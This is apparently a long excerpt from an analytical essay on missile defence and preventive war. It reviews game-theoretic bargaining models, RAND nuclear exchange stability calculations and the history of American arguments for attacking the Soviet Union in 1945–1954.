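Debs and Monteiro prove the general pattern that war becomes less likely as detection improves. At first, better detection leads the investor to build more often, because a watcher with good intelligence is less inclined to attack when it has seen nothing. Once the chance of detection passes 80 percent, the investor is too unlikely to build undetected to justify the cost. The war figures are very high because the model's investor gets no more from peace than from fighting, so an attack costs it only the money it spent on the programme, whereas real governments have much more to lose.

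A large missile defence is much harder to hide than a secret laboratory, because satellites can see radars and interceptor sites. Even so, the threat of attack deters the builder from starting only if *W* is smaller than *G*, and a rival that would suffer nuclear retaliation faces a *W* larger than almost any *G*. The builder can therefore go ahead in full view. Peace holds because the rival puts up with the shift, so the peaceful outcome is worse for the rival than the theory suggests.

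### Why an attack would come late

The rival may know all about the builder's decision but not how close the defence is to working. Bas and Coe's 2012 model deals with this kind of uncertainty. One state already has a new military technology and the other is trying to get it. The two take turns proposing a division of the prize, and the recipient accepts, refuses or attacks. After each peaceful round, chance determines whether the state without the technology acquires it.

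War requires a shift in the odds of winning that is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting and likely enough to come soon. Suppose the leading state would win with 80 percent probability now and 40 percent after its opponent catches up, war costs each side a tenth of the prize in every period from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the programme has the same chance of success each period, the leading state attacks only when that chance is above about 17 percent. *Peaceful Uncertainty* similarly finds that when states have to estimate a coming shift from past and present capabilities, war is less common than the standard models predict.

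A programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances. Bas and Coe show that the case for attacking grows too, so the leading state prefers to put off war until its opponent looks close to succeeding. The danger is that the programme may succeed earlier than expected. They think this helps to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, since American officials expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer.

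The logic also gives the builder a reason to hide its progress. A rival that could follow every step could wait until the last possible moment and then strike, sure of the timing. But when the rival can see very little, the danger is spread over many years, so no single year seems urgent enough to justify war.

War can even come before either side has the technology. A state may expect whichever side gets it first to fight to stop the other from following, and may prefer to fight now if that future looks bad enough. Two countries that are both developing large defences would be in this position. Levy had argued that fear of a later war strengthens the preventive motive, but earlier bargaining models could not produce this effect because power in them always shifted towards the same state.

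In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe split a nuclear programme into an early stage and a final stage. A rival state occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. If the programme is still in the early stage, the rival's suspicion that it has reached the final stage drops to zero. That suspicion then rises every year the rival learns nothing more, and the rival may eventually attack without any new information.

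Suppose an early programme has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the final stage, and a programme in the final stage has a 30 percent chance each year of finishing. After one silent year, the watcher should believe there is a 15 percent chance that the programme is in the final stage. This rises to 41 percent after five silent years but never exceeds 58 percent, because the watcher would know if the programme had finished. A watcher that must be 60 percent confident that the programme is in the final stage would therefore never attack without a warning.

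Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when a state gets the bomb, but a state could finish a missile defence without anyone outside knowing. Silence is therefore more worrying when a state is building a missile defence than when it is building a bomb. After five silent years, the chance that the defence programme is in the final stage or already complete would be 67 percent and still rising.

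### The belief at which the rival should strike

A simple example shows how a noisy warning affects a rival's decision to strike. Suppose a finished defence would mean a loss of 10 for the rival. A limited strike on the builder's radars would mean a loss of 4, including the risk of retaliation, and has an 80 percent chance of stopping the defence. The rival has to decide this year. The defence will be working next year if it is nearly ready now; otherwise it will arrive too late to matter.

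Let *b* be the probability the rival assigns to the defence being nearly ready. On average, the rival loses 10*b* if it waits and 4 + 2*b* if it strikes. The 2*b* is included because one strike in five fails to stop the defence. Striking is therefore better for the rival when *b* is above 50 percent.

The rival starts with *b* at 20 percent. Its satellites then observe a test in which the radars and interceptors work together. A nearly finished system would produce such a test 80 percent of the time, but a builder with an unfinished system would manage to stage one 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

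*b* = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 percent.

That is not enough for the rival to strike. A second warning of the same quality raises *b* to 64 percent, and the rival strikes, although there is still a 36 percent chance that the defence was nowhere near ready. This assumes that the second warning is independent of the first. If both came from the same staged test, *b* would still be 40 percent.

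Now suppose a reliable source will reveal in six months whether the defence is nearly ready. If it is, waiting means a 30 percent chance that it works before then and the rival loses 10, and a 70 percent chance of striking later at an expected cost of 6. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 7.2*b*, and the threshold rises to 77 percent. The rival would strike only after a third warning, which would bring *b* to 83 percent. If the chance of the defence working in that time were 70 percent instead, the threshold would be 59 percent and two warnings would be enough. Bas and Coe expect attacks to come late because the threshold falls as the defence becomes more likely to work soon.

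All of this depends on the expected loss from a strike being fairly small. If it were above 8, even a rival certain that the defence was nearly ready would do better to wait.

### Imperfect intelligence and refused inspections

The builder could try to clear up the doubt by letting inspectors in. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds this option to a game between a state that might build a bomb and an enemy that might destroy it. The first state decides whether to build. If it has not built a bomb, it can prove this by opening its facilities. The enemy receives an intelligence signal that is right more than half the time and, if the facilities are closed, decides whether to attack. It does not know how much inspections would harm the first state. Some states would open up to avoid an attack, while others would refuse even if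 an attack were certain.

In this game, poor intelligence makes the enemy more aggressive and very good intelligence makes it more cautious, even when the signal indicates a bomb. This is because the first state knows how good the intelligence is and will seldom build if it is likely to be caught, so even an alarm from an accurate system can easily be false. If only 2 percent of states in that position build and the system is right 95 percent of the time, only about 28 percent of alarms are correct.

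The game can also end with the first state refusing inspection and the enemy attacking, even though the state has no bomb and the signal correctly indicates this. Jelnov and colleagues see something like this in Saddam Hussein's behaviour before the 2003 war. Full cooperation with inspectors would have shown that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and he thought this would weaken him at home and encourage Iran and Israel to attack. Their follow-up, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (2018), adds that a state without a bomb may even want to provoke an attack, because an attack could win it support.

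The attacks in this model are pinpoint raids like the one on Osirak, which killed 11 people. A rival could not count on an attack against a nuclear-armed builder staying so limited. But the model's point about inspections applies well to defences. A builder whose defence works badly has good reason to keep inspectors out, because it still gains some bargaining power if the rival overestimates the defence. The rival could not tell this refusal from that of a builder whose defence is nearly ready.

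### Missile defence in a contest of nerve

In the models so far, the rival strikes only by deliberate choice. President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence in December 2002. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) examines how that defence would change a crisis with a small nuclear state that neither side wants to turn into a nuclear war.

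Powell builds on the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that when both sides can devastate each other, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, but each can take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control. The crisis continues until one side finds the risk too high or disaster happens. Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. Resolve is higher when winning matters more or backing down hurts more, and lower when the disaster would be worse.

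Suppose the builder values winning a dispute at 5, backing down at −5 and being hit by a nuclear strike at −95. If *x* is the risk that the rival launches a strike, pressing on without a defence is worth 5 − 100*x*, so the builder will accept a risk of up to 10 percent. If a defence stops half of all strikes, and a stopped strike does no harm, pressing on is worth 5 − 50*x*, and the builder will accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

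Suppose the rival will accept at most a 15 percent risk of a launch. Without the defence, the builder backs down at once because it knows it is less resolute and would gain nothing by escalating. If both sides know that the defence works, the rival backs down at once. But if the rival doubts the defence, both sides may expect to win, and the risk of a launch can climb from zero to 15 percent before the rival gives way. The risk of a weapon getting through can climb from zero to 7.5 percent.

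Powell reaches the same conclusion for the United States. A national missile defence would give it more freedom of action and make a small nuclear state more likely to back down, but these effects would be modest unless the defence was very good. The defence would also be likely to raise the risks of a nuclear attack on the United States and of a weapon landing there, unless it was extremely effective. He does not attribute this to overconfidence, because even a government that correctly understood its defence would choose to press its interests harder.

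The builder can therefore exploit its advantage without planning an attack or even becoming more hostile, because being more willing to take risks in ordinary disputes is enough to hurt the rival. Losing such disputes is much less bad than being disarmed and dominated, so it gives the rival a weaker reason for a preventive war. A large nuclear power would also have far more warheads left than the small states Powell had in mind, so the same defence would embolden the builder less against it.

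### Pacing, inspection and limits

The builder and the rival could negotiate how fast the defence is deployed. In the invented timeline, the defence works from 2036 and the rival's new missiles arrive in 2038. The builder could agree not to bring the full system into service until the new missiles are in the field. The rival would then always have a deterrent, and the builder would still have some protection against accidental launches and small nuclear states. The builder would give up two years of dominance, which it should be willing to do unless it planned to exploit that advantage.

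Deploying a defence slowly has drawbacks. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defenders have a large advantage and worst when attackers have an intermediate one, because they then need heavy armaments to deter each other. A half-built defence may push two nuclear powers towards that intermediate range by making a first strike less hopeless. A slow deployment would keep them there longer, so an agreement that only slowed deployment could be worse than none. An agreement also has to preserve enough of the rival's ability to retaliate throughout the deployment.

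In later work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if the alternative is damaging conflict. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict and an early one only by sanctions, yet the late deal must be more generous to the state with the programme. If that state expects a generous offer later, it will refuse an early deal and keep building.

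In missile defence, this means that a rival should avoid hinting that it will concede more once the interceptors are in place, and that negotiations may succeed only when an attack is already tempting. A rival that could never bring itself to attack a nuclear-armed builder would have to threaten something else, such as an expensive arms race that would leave the defence useless.

Offering the builder concessions is difficult because the rival may not know how much the builder wants the defence. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2011) distinguish a state that would benefit little from nuclear weapons from one that is strongly motivated to have them, and find that inducements work only in some circumstances. A builder that cares little about its defence has reason to exaggerate its interest in order to win concessions.

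Bas and Coe note that a state's own statements about its programme's progress are worthless, since it would always say that progress was slow. Verified inspections are informative, and can calm a rival or alarm it. They benefit a state whose programme is moving slowly but not one whose programme is moving fast, so a state would be least willing to admit inspectors when its rival most needed them.

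Inspectors would also learn how the system works and where its radars and command centres are, which the rival would need to know to bomb it or design decoys against it. In the earlier example, a strike had an 80 percent chance of success and was worthwhile above a belief of 50 percent. If inspections raised the chance of success to 95 percent, the threshold would fall to 42 percent. Inspectors could reduce this danger by counting interceptors as they left the factory instead of visiting the sites, but they would then learn little about the software that makes the interceptors useful.

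The security a rival gets from a limit on numbers depends on how long the builder would need to break out of it and how long the rival would need to respond. Suppose a treaty allows 100 interceptors, a threatening defence needs 500, and the builder's factories can make 200 a year. The builder could break out in two years. A rival that needs eight years to field a new missile gets little security from such a treaty, while one that can load extra warheads onto its existing missiles within a year gets much more. The Scowcroft Commission applied the same reasoning when it wanted to keep a large missile in production. The two sides could also limit whatever takes longest to replace. Battleships suited the Washington treaty because a navy that had scrapped them needed years to build more, and large radars would probably suit a missile defence treaty better than interceptors do.

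## Nuclear exchange models: what a half-built defence does to the incentive to strike

Nuclear exchange models use each side's forces to estimate the harm of a nuclear war, which the bargaining models took as given. An analyst counts each side's warheads, decides how many the attacker will aim at enemy missiles and how many at other targets, and calculates how many warheads get through when one side strikes first and the other retaliates with those it has left. Repeating the calculation with the other side striking first shows how much each side gains by going first.

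The best-known models of this kind came from Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked at RAND and explained them in a memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would compare attacking with waiting and possibly being attacked. He calculated the expected loss from waiting as the loss from going second multiplied by the chance that the other side strikes. Cold War analysts usually compared attacking with staying at peace, and could easily show that attacking would leave the Soviet Union worse off. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler call Kent's comparison a more demanding test of nuclear forces than deterrence.

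### Measuring the advantage of going first

Suppose two states each have 2,000 warheads, carried four apiece on 500 missiles. The attacker aims two warheads at each enemy missile and the other 1,000 at bases, factories and cities. If each warhead has a 68 percent chance of destroying the missile it targets, about one missile in ten survives, and the victim can retaliate with about 200 warheads.

Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, turns such numbers into costs. Let *F* be the number of warheads that a first strike lands on targets other than missiles, and *S* the number that the reply lands. Let *k* be one divided by the number of such targets in each country, and let *L* be the weight a state gives to damaging its enemy, compared with avoiding damage to itself. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier sections.) The costs of striking first and of striking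 second are

*C*1 = (1 − e^(−*kS*) + *L*e^(−*kF*))/(1 + *L*)

*C*2 = (1 − e^(−*kF*) + *L*e^(−*kS*))/(1 + *L*).

The expression 1 − e^(−*kS*) is the share of a country's targets that *S* warheads destroy. It rises more slowly as *S* grows, because fewer targets are left for later warheads to hit. The term with *L* penalises a state for the damage it failed to do.

The stability index is *C*1/*C*2. When it is near 1, a state fares about as badly whichever side starts the war, and when it is low, a state does much better by starting it.

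With 1,000 targets in each country and *L* = 0.5, the first strike destroys 63 percent of the victim's targets and the reply destroys 18 percent of the attacker's. *C*1 is then 0.24 and *C*2 is 0.69, so the index is about 0.35.

The index can also be read as a probability. If peace brings no loss, as Kent assumed, the expected loss from waiting is *C*2 times the chance of being attacked, and striking first brings a smaller loss whenever that chance exceeds *C*1/*C*2. A government in this example would be tempted to strike if it put the chance of an enemy attack above 35 percent.

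### Two equal defences

Each interceptor is likely to be more effective against retaliation than against a first strike. An attacker can send hundreds of warheads and decoys at once and hit the defence's radars first, whereas poorly coordinated retaliation meets an undamaged defence whose crews are expecting it.

A partial defence would favour the attacker even if interceptors worked equally well against a first strike and a reply. Canavan's model includes no missile defence, but the simplest way to add one is to subtract the warheads it stops from both the first strike (*F*) and the reply (*S*). A defence that stops 200 warheads removes a fifth of the first strike and all of the reply.

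| Warheads each side can stop | First strike that arrives | Reply that arrives | Cost of striking first | Cost of striking second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 800 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 800 | 200 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

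The index is lowest when the defence can stop the entire retaliatory strike but most of the first strike still gets through. It doesn't return to its starting value until each side can stop about 520 warheads. Two states building defences at the same pace would therefore have to pass the halfway point before they were as safe from a first strike as they had been with no defences.

The low point is deeper for states that care little about hurting the enemy. Canavan found that *L* made almost no difference for two forces of 1,000 three-warhead missiles without defences, but with defences it matters a lot. If *L* is 0.1 in the example above, the index falls from 0.31 with no defence to 0.07 when each side can stop 200 warheads, because an attacker that cares mainly about its own losses would then suffer almost none.

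The number of targets matters even more. If leaders think only about their 50 largest cities (*k* = 1/50) and the forces stay the same, the index is 0.97 without defences, since a reply of 200 warheads would ruin the attacker. It is still 0.81 if each side can stop 100 warheads, but falls to 0.25 at 180 and practically zero at 200. A government that regards a few dozen nuclear explosions as ruin would hardly be tempted to strike behind a mediocre defence, but would be strongly tempted behind one it trusted to stop almost everything.

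### A defence on one side only

If only the builder has the 200-warhead defence, its index falls from 0.35 to about 0.19. If it strikes first, it lands 1,000 warheads on the rival and takes none in return. If it waits and the rival strikes, 800 land on the builder, which can reply with 200.

The rival's index is 0.36, almost the same as before. Striking first has become less useful to the rival because the defence stops some of its warheads, but waiting has also become worse because its retaliation would no longer get through. These changes nearly cancel, so the defence itself gives the rival hardly any new reason to strike. But the rival can also calculate the builder's index, so it knows that the builder would now strike if it put the chance of a rival attack above 19 percent, rather than 35 percent as before. If this convinces the rival that the chance of a builder attack is above 36 percent,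 the rival should strike first, and the builder can follow that reasoning too.

*Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan 2001) models this kind of reasoning as a game in which chance decides which side gets the first opportunity to attack. A state that gets the opportunity may gain little by attacking but still attack because it expects the other side to do so if it doesn't. When Canavan adds a third, weaker state, the strong side has an incentive to strike the weaker state when it can, and the weaker state has an incentive to preempt if forced to.

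Uncertainty about who will be able to strike first discourages states from provoking a confrontation, because the state that provokes it may be the one that gets hit. In Canavan's example of two equal forces with five warheads on each vulnerable missile, a state would have to be about 88 percent sure of striking first to prefer a confrontation to doing nothing. In the running example, his method gives a threshold of 80 percent without defences and 67 percent when each side can stop 200 warheads.

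The rival can undo the defence's effect without attacking. If it adds 200 warheads that the builder cannot find, on submarines or mobile missiles, it can retaliate with 400 and land 200, and both indices return to 0.35. The same warheads in silos would achieve much less, since the builder would destroy most of them before launch. Kent's team also found, though it decided not to emphasise this, that both sides would be less tempted to strike first if one cheated on an arms treaty by hiding extra missiles and the other knew that they existed but not where they were.

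A faster remedy is for the other side to launch its missiles on warning, before the builder's warheads arrive. If the builder expected this, it would also expect 1,800 warheads to get through after its defence stopped 200, and its index would be slightly above 1. Launching on warning needs no new missiles, but a false alarm could start the war.

The builder may object to such remedies even though they make it safer. Around 1985, an American interagency group criticised an arms control proposal that Kent had helped to write for encouraging the Soviet Union to make its nuclear forces less vulnerable. The group removed the criticism only after vigorous protest, according to the RAND memoir.

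### RAND's map of the transition

In *Strategic defenses and the transition to assured survival*, Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk studied the transition from no defences to complete ones. They measured a defence by the number of ballistic missile warheads it could stop. A state has *assured survival* if it can stop every warhead the other side has. It has *conditional survival* if it can stop the other side's retaliation but not a first strike, so it survives only by attacking first.

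In the illustrative example, the United States had 2,000 warheads in 1,000 silos and 3,000 on submarines that the Soviet Union could not find. The Soviet Union had 6,000 warheads in 1,400 silos and 1,000 on submarines. The Soviet Union had 5,000 warheads able to destroy silos, each with a 70 percent chance of success, while the United States had 1,500 with a 40 percent chance. Each side's defences could stop 3,800 warheads.

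In this case, equal defences give only the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. If it does, 1,200 of its 5,000 silo-killers get through and 800 American silo-based warheads survive, assuming the attack sends five warheads at each silo and each has a 24 percent chance of penetrating the defence. Together with its submarine warheads, the United States can reply with 3,800, and the Soviet defence stops all of them. If the United States strikes first, the Soviet defence stops all 1,500 American silo-killers, and the Soviet Union replies with all 7,000 of its warheads, of which 3,200 get through.

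Kent and DeValk repeated this calculation for other combinations of defences and mapped the zones of conditional survival. They found a safe path around both zones. The path widened as missiles and defences became more survivable, and narrowed if the two sides instead built more weapons able to destroy silos. With the forces of the 1980s, the United States would have had to build its defence at nearly twice the Soviet rate and rely heavily on bombers for retaliation while Soviet defences grew. It is hard to imagine the Soviet Union accepting such a schedule.

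Kent says his analysis improved through exchanges with two of the several RAND teams working on the subject at the time. One of these teams published *Strategic defenses and first-strike stability* (Wilkening and Watman, 1986). Kent multiplied the two sides' cost ratios to get a single number for both. In the running example, this product is 0.12 without defences, 0.07 when only the builder can stop 200 warheads, and 0.05 when both sides can.

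Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences generally erode stability when either superpower deploys them in competition with the other's missiles. They thought a low level of defence might stop an accidental launch or a small third-country attack without eroding stability, but the first phase of the planned American system appeared to exceed that level.

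Their map of stability for the forces of about 1989 has a "sinkhole" in the middle, where the United States can stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,000 to 5,000. Stability is higher in all four corners: with no defences, with very strong defences on both sides, and with a strong defence on either side alone. Bombers help explain the sinkhole's shape. The Soviet Union had few bombers and kept few on alert, so it had little to retaliate with once American defences could stop its missiles.

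Kent once showed this map to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran Reagan's programme. The official pointed near the bottom of the sinkhole and said, "This is where we want to be."

The 1986 and 1990 conclusions are compatible. The 1986 study looked for a safe path and found one under strict conditions, whereas the 1990 study examined the usual effects of competing deployments. A builder and its rival are more likely to compete than to coordinate the pace of their defences over many years, so the 1990 finding is the better guide to a defensive transition.

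### Defences that an attacker can destroy

All of these results change if the defence itself is easy to attack. In the last row of the table, each side can stop 1,000 warheads and the index is 1. If whoever strikes first can also blind the other side's radars or shoot down its satellites, the first strike lands 1,000 warheads, the attacker's own defence stops the reply, and the index drops to 0.16, which is worse than having no defences at all.

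The same thing happens in Kent and DeValk's example. If the Soviet Union could disable the American defence before its main attack, that attack would destroy nearly all the American silos. The Soviet defence would then have to stop only the 3,000 submarine warheads, so the Soviet Union would reach conditional survival with a defence about a fifth smaller.

If only the builder has a defence, the rival also has a slightly stronger reason to attack when that defence is vulnerable. The rival's index falls from 0.36 to 0.32 if it can knock out the 200-warhead defence at the start. The change is small because the defence could stop only a small part of the rival's first strike.

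Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, warns that even a limited missile defence is likely to have, or appear to have, the ability to attack satellites as well as missiles. A state that relies on satellites to direct its nuclear forces might then fear losing them in the first minutes of a war.

The Reagan administration adopted a rule about survivability, which Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the president and the secretary of state, set out in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. Under this rule, defences had to be survivable, because otherwise they would tempt an enemy to strike first. They also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome them. The United States would not deploy a system that failed these tests.

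In the running example, the second test is whether 200 extra warheads that the builder cannot find would cost the rival more than the 200-warhead defence cost the builder. If they would cost less, the rival can restore its deterrent and has less need to consider attacking. A defence that passes Nitze's test is therefore more frightening to a rival than one that fails it. Nitze's answer was to reduce missiles as well as build defences. The State Department account of the speech describes ten years of deep cuts followed by a period of transition, and *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, presents this as his attempt to tie Reagan's vision to something achievable.

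In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser doubted that even complete defences would be safe, because a world of near-perfect defences would be very sensitive to small improvements in either side's ability to penetrate them. Under the cost formula, if leaders care about 50 cities, another 100 warheads make no difference to a country already exposed to 1,000. But the first 100 to get through a defence that had been stopping everything would destroy 86 percent of what the country values. Even at the top corner of Kent's map, each side would therefore have to keep watching for a breakthrough and would still fear a closing window.

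### The case for early, partial defences

Advocates of missile defence drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the transition. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that the lack of defences was the root cause of crisis instability, because undefended missiles tempt both sides to fire first. Advocates also argued that even a poor defence would strengthen deterrence, because an attacker could not know which of its warheads would get through.

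The argument about uncertainty has some merit. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it destroys all ten of an opponent's command centres, and each warhead has a 99 percent chance of destroying its target. With one warhead for each centre, the attack has a 90 percent chance of success. If a defence stops one warhead in five at random, that chance falls to about 10 percent. To get back above 90 percent, the attacker needs thirty warheads instead of ten, and there are more things the attack's planner could be wrong about.

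But a large nuclear power can supply the extra warheads, and the builder's defence also protects the builder from retaliation after it attacks. Uncertainty about whether the defence will work may also restrain the builder. If the builder thinks its 200-warhead defence has an even chance of failing completely, its index is 0.27, halfway between the values with and without a defence.

The choice of what to defend first is just as important. The Heritage Foundation paper on managing the transition proposed starting with missile silos, which are easier to defend than cities. Suppose the builder's interceptors protect only its missile sites and stop 200 of the 1,000 warheads aimed at them. About one missile in five now survives instead of one in ten, so the builder can reply with about 415 warheads. The rival's index rises from 0.35 to 0.50. The builder's rises from 0.35 only to 0.38, because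 interceptors at the silos cannot shield its cities from the rival's reply. If both sides defend their missiles in this way, both indices are about 0.54.

So the same number of interceptors can weaken stability or strengthen it, depending on what they defend. To strengthen it, a rival has to believe the interceptors will stay at the silos, but the Heritage paper called for early deployments to be the first stage of a defence of the whole population. It also said that American nuclear weapons would have to deter the Soviet Union from taking military steps to prevent the deployment. A supporter of the programme was therefore acknowledging that the rival might consider a limited preventive strike.

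The Heritage paper raises another difficulty. Canavan found that fewer warheads per missile make an exchange more stable, because an attacker has to use more of its force to destroy each enemy warhead. But a single-warhead missile may not get through a defence. A rival that wants to be safe from a first strike and able to penetrate a defence may need more missiles rather than more warheads on each, which takes longer and costs more.

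More recent arguments concern the number of nuclear powers. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2025) describes the traditional American policy of remaining vulnerable to Russia and China, based on the concern that defences might lead them to build more missiles or feel pressed to strike first in a crisis. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies with three large nuclear powers, because any two could combine to achieve first-strike superiority over the third.

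*First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* finds that small and medium-sized American and Russian defences usually reduce stability when only those two countries are considered, but increase it when other nuclear states are included. In the second case, the incentives of the United States and Russia to strike still rise, but the other countries' incentives fall by more. The overall improvement therefore offers little reassurance to a rival that specifically fears the country building the defence.

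### From a crisis to a peacetime decision

The index measures the temptation to preempt in a crisis, not the case for a preventive war. The difference is clearest at the end of the transition, if only the builder has a defence and it can stop all 2,000 of the rival's warheads. The rival can then no longer damage the builder's missiles or cities, so it doesn't matter which side strikes first, and both indices are 1. Kent's map shows high stability in that corner for the same reason. But the rival has been disarmed, which is the outcome a preventive war by the rival would be meant to avoid.

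The model can roughly account for time by dividing the loss from striking first today by the loss from being struck later. For the rival, striking before the defence exists brings a loss of 0.24. Being struck after it is complete brings a loss of 0.91, because all 2,000 of the builder's warheads arrive and none of the rival's do. Striking early would therefore have the lower expected loss if the rival put the chance of a later attack above 27 percent, compared with 35 percent in a crisis today. For the builder, the loss is 0.12 from striking behind the 200-warhead defence and 0.69 from being struck after the rival has recovered, which gives a threshold of 18 percent. The builder still has the stronger incentive to strike, but looking ahead makes a larger difference to the rival.

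These thresholds look alarmingly low because the model treats the loss of 18 percent of a country's targets as a harm of only 0.18. If leaders instead care about 50 cities, a rival that attacked today would suffer almost as much as one that waited and was attacked later, and its threshold would be about 65 percent. The builder's threshold would be close to zero, but only if it trusted its defence to stop all 200 warheads.

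The cost of peace is also disputed. Kent sets it at zero, but Canavan's 2001 model counts the damage a state at peace isn't doing to its enemy as a cost, which comes to 0.33 when *L* is 0.5. Striking first without any defence costs only 0.24, so the model implies that the state should attack even if it is certain that nobody will attack it. Peace becomes the better choice once *L* is below about 0.29. Because this result depends so heavily on an unmeasurable preference for harming others, it is weak evidence of whether a war is likely. Kent normally used his index only to compare one set of forces with another.

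The running example also leaves out submarines and bombers. Kent and his colleagues found the actual American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s fairly stable, because enough of them would have survived a first strike even on an ordinary day. They also found that sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert in a crisis would reduce the temptation to strike, although many people assumed this made war more likely. Chrzanowski, who ran similar models at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, considers the value of survivable forces the main lesson of this work, and an almost self-evident one. He cautions that exchange models cover only a narrow class of questions about stability, and that their results depend on assumptions about alert rates, prompt launch and what a state must be able to destroy to deter an attack.

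Leaders may not reason this way. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) wrote short scenarios that ended in a nuclear first strike and compared them with research on human error. Most paths to a strike involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that total war was inevitable or that the enemy was almost certain to go first. Davis expects leaders under such pressure to focus on the worst case for an option they reject and the best case for the one they choose.

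Davis also saw reasons for optimism, because political leaders are rarely overawed by technical military calculations and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. His advice was to keep reminding them that a first strike could not prevent such destruction. A half-built defence makes this harder to believe, especially for a government that has spent years telling its public that the defence will work.

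## The archives: American arguments for attacking the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

Between 1945 and 1954 American officials faced something close to the builder's choice. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until August 1949 and a large lead for years afterwards, but officials expected the lead to shrink. American cities were protected by distance and the lack of Soviet bombs rather than by a missile defence, and neither protection would last. Some officers, politicians and scientists concluded that the United States should attack the Soviet Union while it still could.

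### The monopoly years

American planners of the late 1940s expected any war with the Soviet Union to be total. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of war plans, including Pincher, Broiler and Crankshaft, that all opened with an atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. The plans assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. But many airmen thought that no defence could stop a bomber force, so the side that bombed first would have a great advantage.

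A few officers extended this reasoning to justify striking first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, proposed a wider definition of aggression, under which an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy America eventually. Destroying that force early would then be self-defence.

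The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini similarly proposed that the country revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman, they put brackets around these paragraphs and told him that the choice was political and therefore his. Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained in a covering letter that the paragraphs concerned a law that would require the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. This wording fits a preemptive attack better than a preventive war, but the two become hard to tell apart if building a force counts as the start of an attack.

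Truman had few atomic bombs to attack with while the Soviet Union still had none. David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) puts the American stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among the best-known civilian advocates. From 1945 he argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. In November 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School in London that, if Soviet policy did not change, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards with far greater carnage, or submit. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war. Russell objected that he had urged only a threat, and for some years he denied ever having favoured preventive war. He had expected Stalin to give way,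 but in a 1959 BBC interview he acknowledged that he had been prepared to carry out the threat.

The mathematician John von Neumann apparently wanted war with the Soviet Union. His famous remark, that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow he would ask why not today, is second-hand. It comes from a February 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, which dated it to 1950. A letter he wrote in 1951 to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, is firmer evidence. In it he considered a total war with the Soviet Union very probable and concluded that the United States should arm as fast as possible, a much milder position than calling for an immediate attack.

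### The Soviet bomb and NSC 68

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American strategy, led by Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a top secret report that contained the CIA's estimates of the Soviet stockpile. Nitze's team also suggested, for planning purposes, that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs the Soviet Union sent would reach their targets. The last column of the table combines these percentages with the stockpile estimates.

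| Middle of the year | Estimated Soviet bombs | Bombs on target |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 10–27 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 |
| 1954 | 200 | 80–120 |

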